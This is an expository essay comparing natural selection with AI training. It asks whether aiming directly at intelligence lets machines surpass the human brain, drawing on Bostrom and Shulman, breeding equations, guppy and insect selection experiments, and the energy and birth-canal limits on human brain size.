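# Natural selection and AI training compared: can systems trained for intelligence surpass the human brain?

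## The argument that engineers can aim at intelligence and evolution did not

Natural selection, the process by which inherited traits become more or less common according to how many descendants their bearers leave, produced the human brain. Machine learning, a family of methods in which a computer program adjusts itself to data until it performs a task well, produces the artificial systems now compared with it. Both processes improve a design through many small changes, and both need a standard for which changes to keep. In natural selection that standard is reproduction, whereas in machine learning engineers choose it. Several philosophers and computer scientists have concluded from this difference that engineers who reward intelligence itself should get at least as far as evolution, and probably further, because evolution reached human intelligence while rewarding something else.

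General intelligence means, in this debate, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

### What each process rewards

Selection acts wherever organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants out-reproduce others. It favours reproductive fitness, an organism's expected contribution of gene copies to later generations. Counting surviving offspring gives a first approximation. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that biologists sometimes need inclusive fitness instead, which also includes the effect of an organism's genes on its relatives. A better memory spreads through a population only if the animals that have it leave more descendants despite the burden of the extra brain tissue. Selection has no foresight, so saying that evolution "aimed at" a trait is shorthand for saying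 that the trait increased fitness.

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, many billions of them in the largest models. Engineers pick a training objective, the quantity that training will raise or lower, such as the size of the network's errors on a set of labelled pictures. They then adjust the settings by a method called gradient descent. After the network processes some examples, the computer calculates, for every setting at once, how much a slight increase would help or hurt the objective. It then shifts all the settings a little in the direction that helps most. This cycle repeats, often millions of times.

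Genes mutate at random with respect to what would be useful, and the only feedback comes from births and deaths. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) cites work according to which selection can add only a few bits of information to the genome per generation. According to the same paper, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of the population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is about 230,000 years.

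Engineers can't train a network directly for intelligence either, because nobody can write intelligence down as a formula. They instead use proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for intelligence, such as test scores, games won or words correctly predicted. A network can improve on a proxy without becoming more intelligent.

Two searches produced the human mind, and the argument about aim concerns only the first, evolution's search over genomes. Across many generations, evolution shaped how a brain grows, what the animal finds rewarding and how connections between neurons change with experience. The second search is learning, which searches over the connections themselves within one lifetime. It takes years and leaves the genome unchanged, so a child who learns French does not pass it on genetically. Evolution selected for fitness rather than intelligence, but a brain that evolved because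 it helped its owners reproduce may still learn by a rule that is very well directed at, for instance, predicting what will happen next.

Training a network partly resembles both lifetime learning and evolution. Like lifetime learning, gradient descent changes connection strengths in response to data. But it usually starts from random settings, so it also has to supply much of what a newborn gets from the genome. Engineers search over designs, learning rules and data, which is roughly the role evolution played.

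### The argument and where it came from

In numbered steps the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection rewards reproductive fitness.
2. Intelligence is one contributor to fitness among many, so it received only part of the selection pressure on human ancestors.
3. Engineers can reward cognitive performance directly.
4. Optimisation gets further on a quantity when it rewards that quantity directly.
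5. Therefore machines will surpass humans in general intelligence.

The argument needs two more assumptions to reach its conclusion, and neither comes from biology. The first is that engineers' search methods are powerful enough. Even engineers who aimed perfectly at intelligence might never catch up with evolution if their methods were weak, because evolution aimed poorly but had hundreds of millions of years. The second is that intelligence above the human level is possible in machines that people can build.

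The five steps combine claims that different authors made over some forty years. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes an early version of the argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued in 1976 that the several examples of intelligence in nature should give engineers confidence of matching them soon. Moravec compared the case to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air machines were possible before anyone built one. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a tighter version, arguing that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Both arguments start from the fact that intelligence exists in nature, and neither depends on what selection rewarded.

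Shulman and Bostrom cite a 2008 discussion by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, for the point that fitness in nature does not depend only on intelligence. They also cite it for the idea of an artificial environment in which fitness depends on a graded series of pure intelligence tests. Another reason for Legg's optimism was that nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so engineers could skip most of the history of life.

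Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments. The first, the argument from problem difficulty, is that blind evolution produced human intelligence without extraordinary luck, so the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, is the narrower claim that artificial evolution should produce comparable results once computers can repeat the relevant amount of selection. Aiming at intelligence matters to the second argument because it reduces the computation needed. If only a small part of natural selection went into intelligence, engineers need not repeat the rest. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how large this reduction is, and they judged straightforward repetition to be far beyond any computer then foreseeable.

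They also acknowledge a weakness in the argument from problem difficulty. The step from "evolution managed it" to "engineers will manage it" depends on confidence in engineers, which must have some basis other than evolution. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that had been extremely hard for evolution.

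All of this concerns whether human-level AI is feasible. A recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still presents the argument that way, saying that purposeful engineering should achieve results similar to evolution's, more efficiently. It also repeats Shulman and Bostrom's finding that the argument survives the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have observers to consider the question. The evolutionary record gives much weaker support to the separate claim that AI will surpass humans. The human brain shows that matter can reach human-level intelligence, but no more intelligent animal exists to show that it can go further.

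Bostrom (2014) does make the further claim in *Superintelligence* that human-level machine intelligence is "not the final destination", and he expects progress to continue straight past it. In his opening chapter, he supports this with an argument from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would then design better ones still. Good's argument is about feedback, and whether it holds does not depend on what natural selection rewarded. It also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it cannot explain how the first such machine comes about.

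The two claims are closer than they look in one respect. Shulman and Bostrom count a system as human-level if it matches or exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest, and they think exact parity everywhere is unlikely because software already outperforms people in many fields. A machine that had just caught up in its weakest area would be well ahead in its strongest. But the argument's conclusion is about a lead in learning unfamiliar tasks, which differs from a calculator's lead in arithmetic.

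### How much of evolution's selection went to intelligence

On the strong reading of Premise 2, selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, and intelligence arose as a by-product. On the weak reading, selection did act on intelligence, but only partly, and only to the extent that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The strong reading is hard to believe for general intelligence. Selection tends to shrink an organ that uses as much energy as the brain unless the organ helps the animal survive or reproduce. Bostrom and colleagues mention that bats that hunt in uncluttered places, where food needs are high and cognitive demands are low, have small brains relative to their bodies. Octopuses and crows, which are distantly related to humans and to each other, both evolved complex learning and tool use. This suggests that selection repeatedly favored intelligence where it was useful.

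The strong reading is much more plausible for some narrow skills. Bostrom and colleagues observe that human ancestors underwent little specific selection for formal mathematics or literacy, and they suspect that fairly minor neurological changes might improve both a great deal. But they contrast these skills with general learning ability, which selection did favour and which people now use for algebra and reading. A machine that beats people at algebra therefore surpasses them at something evolution hardly selected for, which is much less significant than surpassing them at general learning.

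That leaves the weak reading, which Shulman and Bostrom also hold. They list reasons why greater intelligence can fail to increase an animal's fitness. It uses energy, it can delay maturity, and it helps little in a very deadly environment, where an animal will probably die too young to benefit from what it learns. Selection for intelligence should therefore stop at the point where a bit more would harm fitness as much as help it. If human brains are near such a point, the human level is where more intelligence stopped increasing the fitness of a foraging primate. It need not be anywhere near the limit of what a brain or a machine could do.

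*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and argues that general intelligence may be harmful to the beings that possess it, citing nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers. The paper therefore urges caution about building such minds at all. It also follows that the worse intelligence is for survival, the less we can infer about any ceiling from the human level, because selection would have acted more strongly against higher intelligence.

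*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) challenges premise 3 by drawing the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. Evolution made the brain with no objective function, designer or reward model, and the paper concludes that genuine intelligence has come from a process "containing no proxy objectives whatsoever". An engineer's explicit target would then be a handicap. The objection has some force. Fitness is a summary of which genes got copied, not a score that anyone calculates, so an animal cannot fake it in the way that a program can exploit a flawed test. But this shows only that fitness is not a proxy for fitness itself. It is a poor proxy for intelligence, since tapeworms reproduce successfully without being intelligent. Premise 3 therefore depends on engineers finding a proxy that tracks intelligence more closely than reproductive success does, and that keeps tracking it under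 heavy optimisation. The first requirement seems easy to meet, but the second is much less certain.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Anyone who proposes to improve on an evolved system should explain why evolution has not already made the improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg call this demand the evolutionary optimality challenge. They devised it to sort promising proposals for human enhancement from those likely to backfire. Human enhancement here means drugs, genetic changes and other interventions that would take a healthy person beyond the normal range. The 2021 version, written with van der Merwe, gives three kinds of acceptable answer.

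In an altered tradeoff, conditions have changed and the old compromise is no longer the best one. Food was often scarce for hunter-gatherers, so a brain that burned more energy was a risk. Most people in rich countries could now easily eat enough to supply the extra energy.

Evolutionary incapacity covers improvements that evolution could not reach, or had not reached yet. Some materials are unavailable to it, so no organism is likely to grow high-performance silicon chips. A population can also be stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although a larger one would help. The appendix may be an example, because a smaller appendix gets inflamed more easily, so selection may be unable to shrink it step by step even if having none would be better. In other cases, a useful gene has not had time to spread. The ability to digest milk as an adult has been under selection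 for 5,000 to 10,000 years, and only about 35 per cent of adults worldwide have it.

The remaining answer is value discordance, which means that people want things that fitness does not reward. They can therefore improve a body by their own standards without being better engineers than evolution. Contraception is the clearest example, because natural selection would not be expected to favor an off-switch for fertility.

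Value discordance is another name for the argument about aims. Where people and natural selection favour a trait equally, discordance can't explain why evolution would have left room for improvement, and an apparently easy improvement probably has a hidden drawback. Intelligence is an intermediate case, because people value it for its own sake and for what it brings, whereas selection favoured it only until more of it stopped improving reproductive success. Discordance can explain room for improvement only beyond that point.

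The challenge also applies differently to machines than to enhancement. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate value discordance with a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could convert one into a crude rain-collecting device. The technician starts with a working car, just as someone who enhances a human starts with a working brain. Someone who builds a machine has to create the intelligence as well as redirect it, so value discordance is a weaker answer for AI than for enhancement. The other two answers are stronger, because a computer runs on mains electricity, never has to pass through a birth canal, and can be made of silicon. Bostrom and colleagues allow, in a note, that at more advanced stages of technology it becomes more reasonable to expect people to outdo evolution even at what it selects for.

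A machine might surpass the brain through any of three advantages: a better-aimed objective, a better search method, or freedom from the body's constraints. Shulman and Bostrom combine these in one list of natural selection's inefficiencies, but the items are easy to separate. Selection spent on the arms race between immune systems and parasites was not aimed at intelligence. Natural selection is also a poor search method because it endlessly repeats mutations that have always been lethal, gets stuck in local optima, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations have similar effects. Energy use and slow maturation are constraints of the body.

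The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* bases its case on the body's physical limits alone. It denies that human ability is a "natural plateau" and explains the human level by the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. It notes that nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and that a machine can pass them about four million times faster. That ratio is the speed of light divided by 75 metres per second, so it is an upper limit on the advantage in transmission speed and tells us little about how fast a machine thinks. All these physical limits could exist even if evolution had selected only for intelligence, so they support the conclusion in step 5 but not premise 4.

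### What a direct aim is worth

Animal breeders have a formula for the effect of aim. The breeder's equation predicts how far the average of a trait moves in one generation when only some of the animals become parents:

R = i × h² × σ

The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population average, in standard deviations. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on. The trait's standard deviation is σ.

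Suppose a breeder breeds only from the top 25 per cent of animals on a problem-solving test. If scores follow a bell curve, these parents average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, a figure called the selection intensity. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation averages 1.27 × 0.5 = 0.64 standard deviations higher than the last.

Now suppose the breeder selects on something else, such as growth rate, and problem-solving merely shares some genes with it. The change in problem-solving is then a correlated response:

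C = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ

Here h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait that was not selected. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the same genes push both traits in the same direction. If both heritabilities are 0.5, h₁ times h₂ is also 0.5, so the correlated response is the direct response times r.

| What the breeder selects on | Genetic correlation with problem-solving | Change in problem-solving per generation, in standard deviations |
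|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving itself | 1 | 0.64 |
| An imperfect test of it | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| A loosely related trait | 0.1 | 0.064 |
| A trait that trades off against it | −0.1 | −0.064 |

With a correlation of 0.1, indirect selection takes ten generations to do what direct selection does in one. If the correlation is negative, the animals get steadily worse at solving problems even as the trait the breeder selects for improves.

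Natural selection on human brains seems to have been much weaker than this. Bostrom and colleagues quote an estimate of 0.0004 per generation for the selection differential on human brain weight during the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch that ended about 11,700 years ago. They give no unit, but if it is standard deviations, the breeder in the example selects about 3,000 times as hard. However, a selection differential is a net figure, so a tiny one could also result from strong pressures in opposite directions that nearly cancelled.

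These numbers measure how fast selection changes intelligence, but premise 4 is about how far selection can take it, and even slow change can add up to a lot over enough generations. Once the genetic correlation between intelligence and fitness falls to zero, selection for fitness stops changing intelligence, while a breeder who selects for intelligence itself can keep raising it as long as useful genetic variation lasts. On the weak reading of premise 2, a correlation of zero is roughly what one would expect in a species whose brain had grown until a larger one would no longer improve fitness. The formulas therefore support premise 4 in a limited form, that aiming directly at intelligence gets further than aiming at it indirectly *if the search is otherwise the same*.

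They also simplify heavily, predicting one generation at a time and assuming that the small effects of many genes add up. Over a longer run, selection uses up variation and changes both the heritabilities and the genetic correlation, so multiplying 0.64 by a hundred would not reliably estimate the change over a hundred generations. The example assumes that the breeder selects mothers and fathers equally strictly and that the environment stays the same. The values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 are illustrative and do not describe a real species. Neural networks have no heritability, and gradient descent does not choose parents, so only the qualitative lesson carries over to machines, which is that the quantity under selection changes most and other quantities change to the extent that they are tied to it.

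The row for the imperfect test is closest to an engineer's position. Even a breeder who wants only intelligence has to select on a test score, so the gain in intelligence is a correlated response. The correlation can weaken as selection continues and the animals get better at whatever is peculiar to the test. Strong selection on problem-solving also changes the other traits that share genes with it, including traits an animal needs to feed itself, resist disease and raise young. A breeder can make up for some of these changes by providing food, warmth and protection from predators.

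## Guppies bred for larger brains

In 2011, a team in Sweden that included the biologists Alexander Kotrschal and Niclas Kolm began a real version of that example by breeding guppies, small river fish from Trinidad, for brain size. Larger brains spread in the laboratory because the team selected for them, regardless of any disadvantage to the fish. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of what happens when a breeder, rather than natural selection, favors larger brains.

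### Six lines of fish

Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the team let each pair produce at least two broods before dissecting the parents. Larger fish have larger brains, but the team wanted brains that were large for the fish's body size. They fitted a line that predicted brain weight from body length and scored each fish by how far its brain weight was above or below it.

*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) describes the selection, which began with three separate replicates of 75 pairs. Within each replicate, the researchers added the father's score to the mother's. Offspring of the 15 pairs with the highest totals founded an up-selected line, and those of the 15 pairs with the lowest totals founded a down-selected line. The researchers repeated this every generation and never mated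 full siblings. Traits drift by chance in populations this small, but chance is unlikely to push all three up-selected lines up and all three down-selected lines down.

The fish responded quickly to selection. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, reported a gap of about 9 per cent between the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations. A later paper, *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size in visual acuity*, reports a gap of 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, found a gap of 15.4 per cent among the fifth-generation females they examined. The gap seems to have grown more slowly after the second generation, although these figures come from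 different samples of fish and aren't directly comparable. The heritability of relative brain size in males, calculated from the lines' actual response to selection, was 0.45, close to the 0.5 assumed in the breeding example.

These percentages overstate what selection for larger brains achieved, because they compare large-brained fish with small-brained fish rather than with unselected ones. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2015) compared both groups with the unselected population after three generations. Large-brained fish had heavier brains than unselected fish, by 3.9 per cent in males and 4.0 per cent in females. Small-brained fish had lighter brains, by 8.1 per cent in males and 2.8 per cent in females. These differences are a little uncertain, because the unselected fish lived in large, crowded tanks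 while each selected pair had a small tank to itself.

Chen and colleagues also looked for the genes responsible. They argue that the lines changed too fast, and too similarly, for new mutations to explain it, so selection must have worked on variants that the founding fish already carried. When they compared gene activity in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, only one gene, *Angiopoietin-1*, differed clearly between large-brained and small-brained adults. It helps regulate blood vessel growth, and partly blocking it in zebrafish larvae gave them smaller brains. This is good evidence that the gene affects brain size, but the researchers counted only differences in activity of at least twofold, so they could have missed many smaller genetic effects.

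Marhounová and colleagues checked whether the heavier brains contained more neurons or just more supporting tissue. They broke brains down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that carried a marker of neurons. A female guppy's brain held about 4.3 million neurons on average. Females from the large-brained lines had 11.9 per cent more neurons than females from the small-brained lines, at about the same density.

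### Counting and finding a way through a maze

The first test of ability was numerical. The team put cards with two symbols at one side of a tank and cards with four at the other, and fed each fish beside only one of the two numbers. They then showed the cards without food and recorded which side the fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained females (p = 0.006, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about six times in a thousand). Males showed no such difference.

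One possible reason was that food motivates male guppies less than access to females does. In the 2014 experiment, Kotrschal and colleagues therefore put a female at the end of a maze with two dead ends and ran 36 males through it once a day for two weeks. The large-brained and small-brained males did not differ significantly on the first day, but over the last three days the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males 86. Swimming ability probably doesn't explain the gap, because a guppy at its sustained top speed could have covered the shortest route in under 8 seconds. The final difference is fairly secure, but the evidence that the large-brained males learned at a faster rate is weaker. When the team left out the first day, that result weakened to p = 0.064, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

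Both tests compared large-brained fish only with small-brained fish, not with an unselected group, which limits what they can add to the argument about aim. Selection moved the small-brained males about twice as far from the starting population as the large-brained males, so some of the gap in maze performance may reflect poorer learning in the small-brained lines rather than better learning in the large-brained lines.

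### The objection that brain size is a poor stand-in for cognition

Biologists have often used brain size as a proxy for intelligence when comparing species. Healy and Rowe (2006), in *A critique of comparative studies of brain size*, questioned what the measure means and criticised attempts to link complex behaviour to parts of the brain that have many functions. The measurements can also be unreliable. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses of cognitive evolution*, found that figures for more than 1,000 bird species varied substantially between datasets.

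A breeding experiment avoids much of this, since the fish belong to one species and one team weighs the brains. But in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that the guppies' results on the counting test showed better cognition either. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

Healy and Rowe suggested that small-brained fish might not have fed during training, in which case they had no chance to learn. The team replied that the fish got no other food and all ate every day. Large-brained fish might also have preferred four symbols to two from the start, but the team had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference. Healy and Rowe also proposed that fish with a larger optic tectum, the region that processes vision, might notice visual signs more easily. The team replied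 that the relative sizes of brain regions did not differ between the lines, and Marhounová and colleagues note that later work found no difference in sharpness of sight.

Hunger is harder to rule out as an explanation. If a large brain needs more energy, large-brained females may search harder for food and so learn more about where it is. The team pointed to a trial with 24 fish that found no significant difference in willingness to eat. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) later reported a larger trial, in which large-brained females ate an average of 46.7 pellets per feeding bout and small-brained females ate 37.4. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimates were so imprecise that the trial could easily have failed to detect a real difference in appetite.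 The maze is better evidence against the hunger explanation, because its reward was not food and large-brained males were no quicker to leave the starting compartment.

The replies answer most of the specific doubts, and the neuron counts help answer the general one, but brain size is still not the same as intelligence. The team selected for brain weight, an imperfect measure of intelligence, so the better maze performance was a correlated response to that selection.

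Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, trained 96 female guppies to find food under either a red or a yellow disc. After 30 trials they switched the rewarded colour, and they repeated this for ten reversals. An animal that learns a rule, roughly "if this colour stops giving food, try the other", should adapt faster with each reversal. Learning such a rule is closer to general intelligence than learning a single route, because the animal has to use what it learned from one problem in the next.

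Large-brained females were no better at learning the rule. Neither group improved from one reversal to the next, and both made more errors as the test went on. Large-brained females did learn faster within each reversal, but they also made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch, which Boussard and colleagues interpret as better memory. The fish could not know that the colours had changed, so one that remembered last week's training well would go to the wrong disc. Because both groups failed to learn the rule, the experiment is a weak test of whether brain size affects rule-learning. It does show that a brain about 15 per cent larger was not enough to produce the ability.

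### What the larger brains cost

The large-brained lines had smaller guts than the small-brained lines, by 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females. Scientific American reports that the large-brained fish in the first study also had 19 per cent fewer offspring. These changes fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that a species can support a bigger brain only by using less energy on another organ that needs a lot of it.

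A fish with a smaller gut might make up for it by eating more or digesting better. Kotrschal and colleagues found no reliable sign of either, though the digestion result rests on only 12 measurements. Large-brained females grew more slowly during their first ten weeks, when small guppies are at the greatest risk, but the difference in size had disappeared by age two.

The laboratory fish faced no predators, so the team also had to test whether a larger brain would be a net advantage under threat. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) built six artificial streams with shallow refuges and put 800 adult guppies in each, divided equally by sex and brain size. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to every stream. They counted the survivors weekly until week 20.

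| Group | Alive at the end |
|---|---|
| Large-brained females | 50.2% |
| Small-brained females | 43.6% |
| Large-brained males | 38.3% |
| Small-brained males | 40.0% |

Large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer on average than small-brained females. Brain size made no detectable difference to male survival. The team suspects that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are also more colourful and so easier to see. If so, selecting for brain size also changed colouring, which strongly affected the risk of predation. But nobody systematically recorded how the cichlids hunted, so both this explanation and the idea that large-brained females escaped because they were cleverer are inferences from the survival counts.

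The larger brain's benefits and drawbacks may nearly balance. The large-brained females were 1.15 times as likely as the small-brained females to be alive at the end, and they had about 0.81 times as many offspring. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of 0.93, a slight disadvantage overall. This doesn't measure fitness, because the two figures come from different generations, the danger from predators depended on how the team set up the streams, and the fish had nearly as much food as they could eat. The larger brain would probably have been a greater disadvantage with scarcer food, and it might have been an advantage overall with more predators. A near-balance is still what we would expect if selection on wild guppies had enlarged the brain until further growth brought no net benefit.

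### Selecting on learning itself

Other researchers have bred insects directly for learning, which removes the doubt about brain size. Mery and Kawecki did this with fruit flies, and larvae from the lines that learned better competed less well when food was very scarce. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015) ask in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* why most animals learn only moderately well if learning is useful and flies can evolve to do it better. They suggest that natural selection may not favor better learning, that the necessary genetic variation may be missing, or that the disadvantages of better learning may outweigh its benefits.

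To find out, they crossed 12 inbred lines of flies from a Swiss population in every combination and trained the offspring to avoid a smell that had come with mechanical shocks. Between 73 and 83 per cent of the flies then chose correctly, depending on the line, and this variation came mainly from ordinary inherited differences. Selection therefore had plenty of variation to act on, which makes the second answer unlikely for these flies.

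The evidence that better learning comes at the expense of other traits was weaker than Mery and Kawecki's result would suggest. Nepoux and colleagues found no genetic correlation between learning and survival on poor food, speed of development or resistance to infection. However, they tested only 12 lines, which is few for detecting a correlation. These were the survivors of an original 50, most of which had died out during or after inbreeding. Larvae raised on poor food also face somewhat different conditions from larvae competing for it.

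Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in the pupae of flies, gave similar results. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) describes lines selected for how well females remembered, a day later, which colour had signalled a host. On an index where 0 means no learning and 100 means perfect choice, the selected lines rose from 23 to 34 in ten generations, which means the share of wasps that chose correctly rose from about 62 to 67 per cent. The index varied a lot between generations, so a comparison within one generation is more reliable. In generation 32, lines that the researchers had stopped selecting 22 generations earlier still scored 16.6 points above the controls.

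Liefting and colleagues looked for costs in lifespan, fat reserves, body size, egg number, offspring and other kinds of memory, and found no significant ones. Earlier work on the same wasps had found no difference in brain size either, so these insects learned better without a larger brain. A small cost may still exist. Lines under no further selection scored lower than lines still selected every six or seven generations, which Liefting and colleagues interpreted as a slow return towards the original level. But the occasional selection could also have raised the scores of its lines further, which would produce the same gap without any cost. The lifespan result does not exclude a sizeable cost either, because it is compatible with anything from a 12 per cent lower to a 69 per cent higher death rate in the selected wasps. The wasps also had honey and water and faced no enemies, which could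 have hidden a cost that appears in harsher conditions.

### How far a few generations can reach

All three species had genetic variation that could have produced larger brains or better learning, and natural selection had not used it up. Selective breeding increased brain size or learning ability within a few generations. This supports the limited form of premise 4, that selecting for a quantity raises it further than selecting for reproduction does. It also fits the weak reading of premise 2, since at least in the guppies and Mery and Kawecki's flies, there were identifiable reasons why natural selection had not increased these traits further.

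Besides changing the aim of selection, the breeders supplied food and kept predators away, which lifted some of the body's constraints. A guppy line with smaller guts and fewer young can persist in a tank because somebody feeds it. It is unclear how much of the gain would survive without that help, and the answer may differ between species. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the expensive-tissue hypothesis, said she was wary of extending the guppy result to other animals and wanted to see the work repeated in mammals such as mice.

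None of these experiments ran long enough to find a limit. Selection over a few generations mostly reshuffles genetic variants already present, and each round of breeding from 15 pairs loses some of them. Once every fish in a line carries the useful variants, further progress depends on new mutations, which arise slowly. The drawbacks of a larger brain may also grow faster than its benefits. A guppy that can manage with a slightly smaller gut in exchange for a brain 4 per cent heavier can't necessarily manage with ten times that reduction for a brain 40 per cent heavier.

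If the large-brained lines had kept gaining 4 per cent every three generations, their brains would have doubled in weight in a little over 50 generations. There is no reason to think they would have kept up that pace, and the gap between the lines already seemed to be widening more slowly by the fifth generation. Even if their brains had doubled, we would not know what the extra neurons could do. The large-brained fish passed tests that involved one route or one pair of signals, but failed to find the general rule when Boussard and colleagues gave them a problem that required one.

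## The human brain and the costs that limited it

Selective breeding made guppy brains a few per cent heavier. Natural selection enlarged the brains of hominins, humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line, much more. The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 millilitres, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, whereas the average for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age. Most of that growth came in the past four million years, when the brain roughly tripled. Not all hominins had large brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 millilitres, as *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points out.

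Human brain size has since stopped increasing and has fallen slightly. Why it stopped increasing matters for the argument about machines, because a limit that comes from the body may not apply to a computer.

### What a larger brain costs

The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest, so a kilogram of brain uses about ten times as much energy as an average kilogram of the body. In newborns the brain's share of energy is 65 per cent, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. The total power is still small. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) uses an estimate of 313 megajoules per kilogram per year for the upkeep of brain tissue. That is about 10 watts per kilogram, or 14 watts for a 1.4-kilogram brain, compared with the usually quoted 20 watts.

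Energy limits computers too, but much less strictly. A forager had to find enough food to fuel the brain every day and could not eat ten times as much to support a brain ten times as large. The owner of a data centre can buy ten times as much electricity if the results are worth the money and the grid can supply it.

A large brain also takes a long time to grow. Older studies found that children reach at least 90 per cent of adult brain size by the age of five to seven, but larger brain-scan studies put the peak at about 12. Chimpanzees reach theirs between two and five. A growing child eats and learns but has no offspring, and may die before having any. Training a neural network is also slow and expensive, but engineers need to do it only once because they can copy the trained network onto thousands of machines.

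Signals take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Thicker axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's signals) would reduce the delay, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. In most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons, which pushes the neurons further apart. Primates largely avoid this because most of their cortical neurons stay small. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Distance delays signals in computers too, and engineers who train one network on thousands of chips work hard to stop the chips from waiting for each other. But light in a glass fibre travels so much faster than a nerve impulse that a computer can be far larger than a brain before the delay becomes as serious.

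Smaller neurons could sit closer together, but electrical noise limits how small they can get. A neuron produces its signals with ion channels, protein valves that heat can open by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that a few accidental openings make no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where a single accidental opening can set off a signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second.

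Transistors have a similar problem. When the newest ones measured 22 nanometres, Scientific American predicted that single atoms would make them unpredictable at about 10 nanometres. Engineers can respond with new materials, a new design or error-correcting circuits, whereas evolution has to keep working with parts that animals have had for half a billion years. Even for neurons, Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

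### Did the birth canal set the limit?

A human newborn's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this the obstetrical dilemma. Walking upright favoured a compact pelvis, but larger brains favoured a roomy birth canal, so humans came to give birth while the baby's head was still fairly small. A human newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates.

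Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a rival view, that labour starts when the fetus needs more energy than the mother's metabolism can supply. They put her maximum energy use at about 2.1 times her normal resting rate. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) tested this in *Take it to the limit* by pooling 12 studies of 303 women. The proposed limit had come from a single study of 12 British women, and the women's average energy use exceeded it in a third of the pooled studies. Average energy use also rose steadily through pregnancy instead of levelling off before birth. They calculated that a fetus would have to weigh about 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks for its needs to bring the mother to the limit. This is good evidence that metabolism does not usually set the date of birth, but it does not show that the pelvis does.

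Humans are also less unusual than Washburn's account suggests. *Comparative primate analysis* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compared newborn heads with three-dimensional measurements of mothers' pelvises. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but bushbabies, patas monkeys and squirrel monkeys had tighter ones. A newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the mother's pelvic opening, although being born face first helps. A tighter fit than the human one is therefore survivable, but it can be dangerous. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16 per cent of infants were stillborn.

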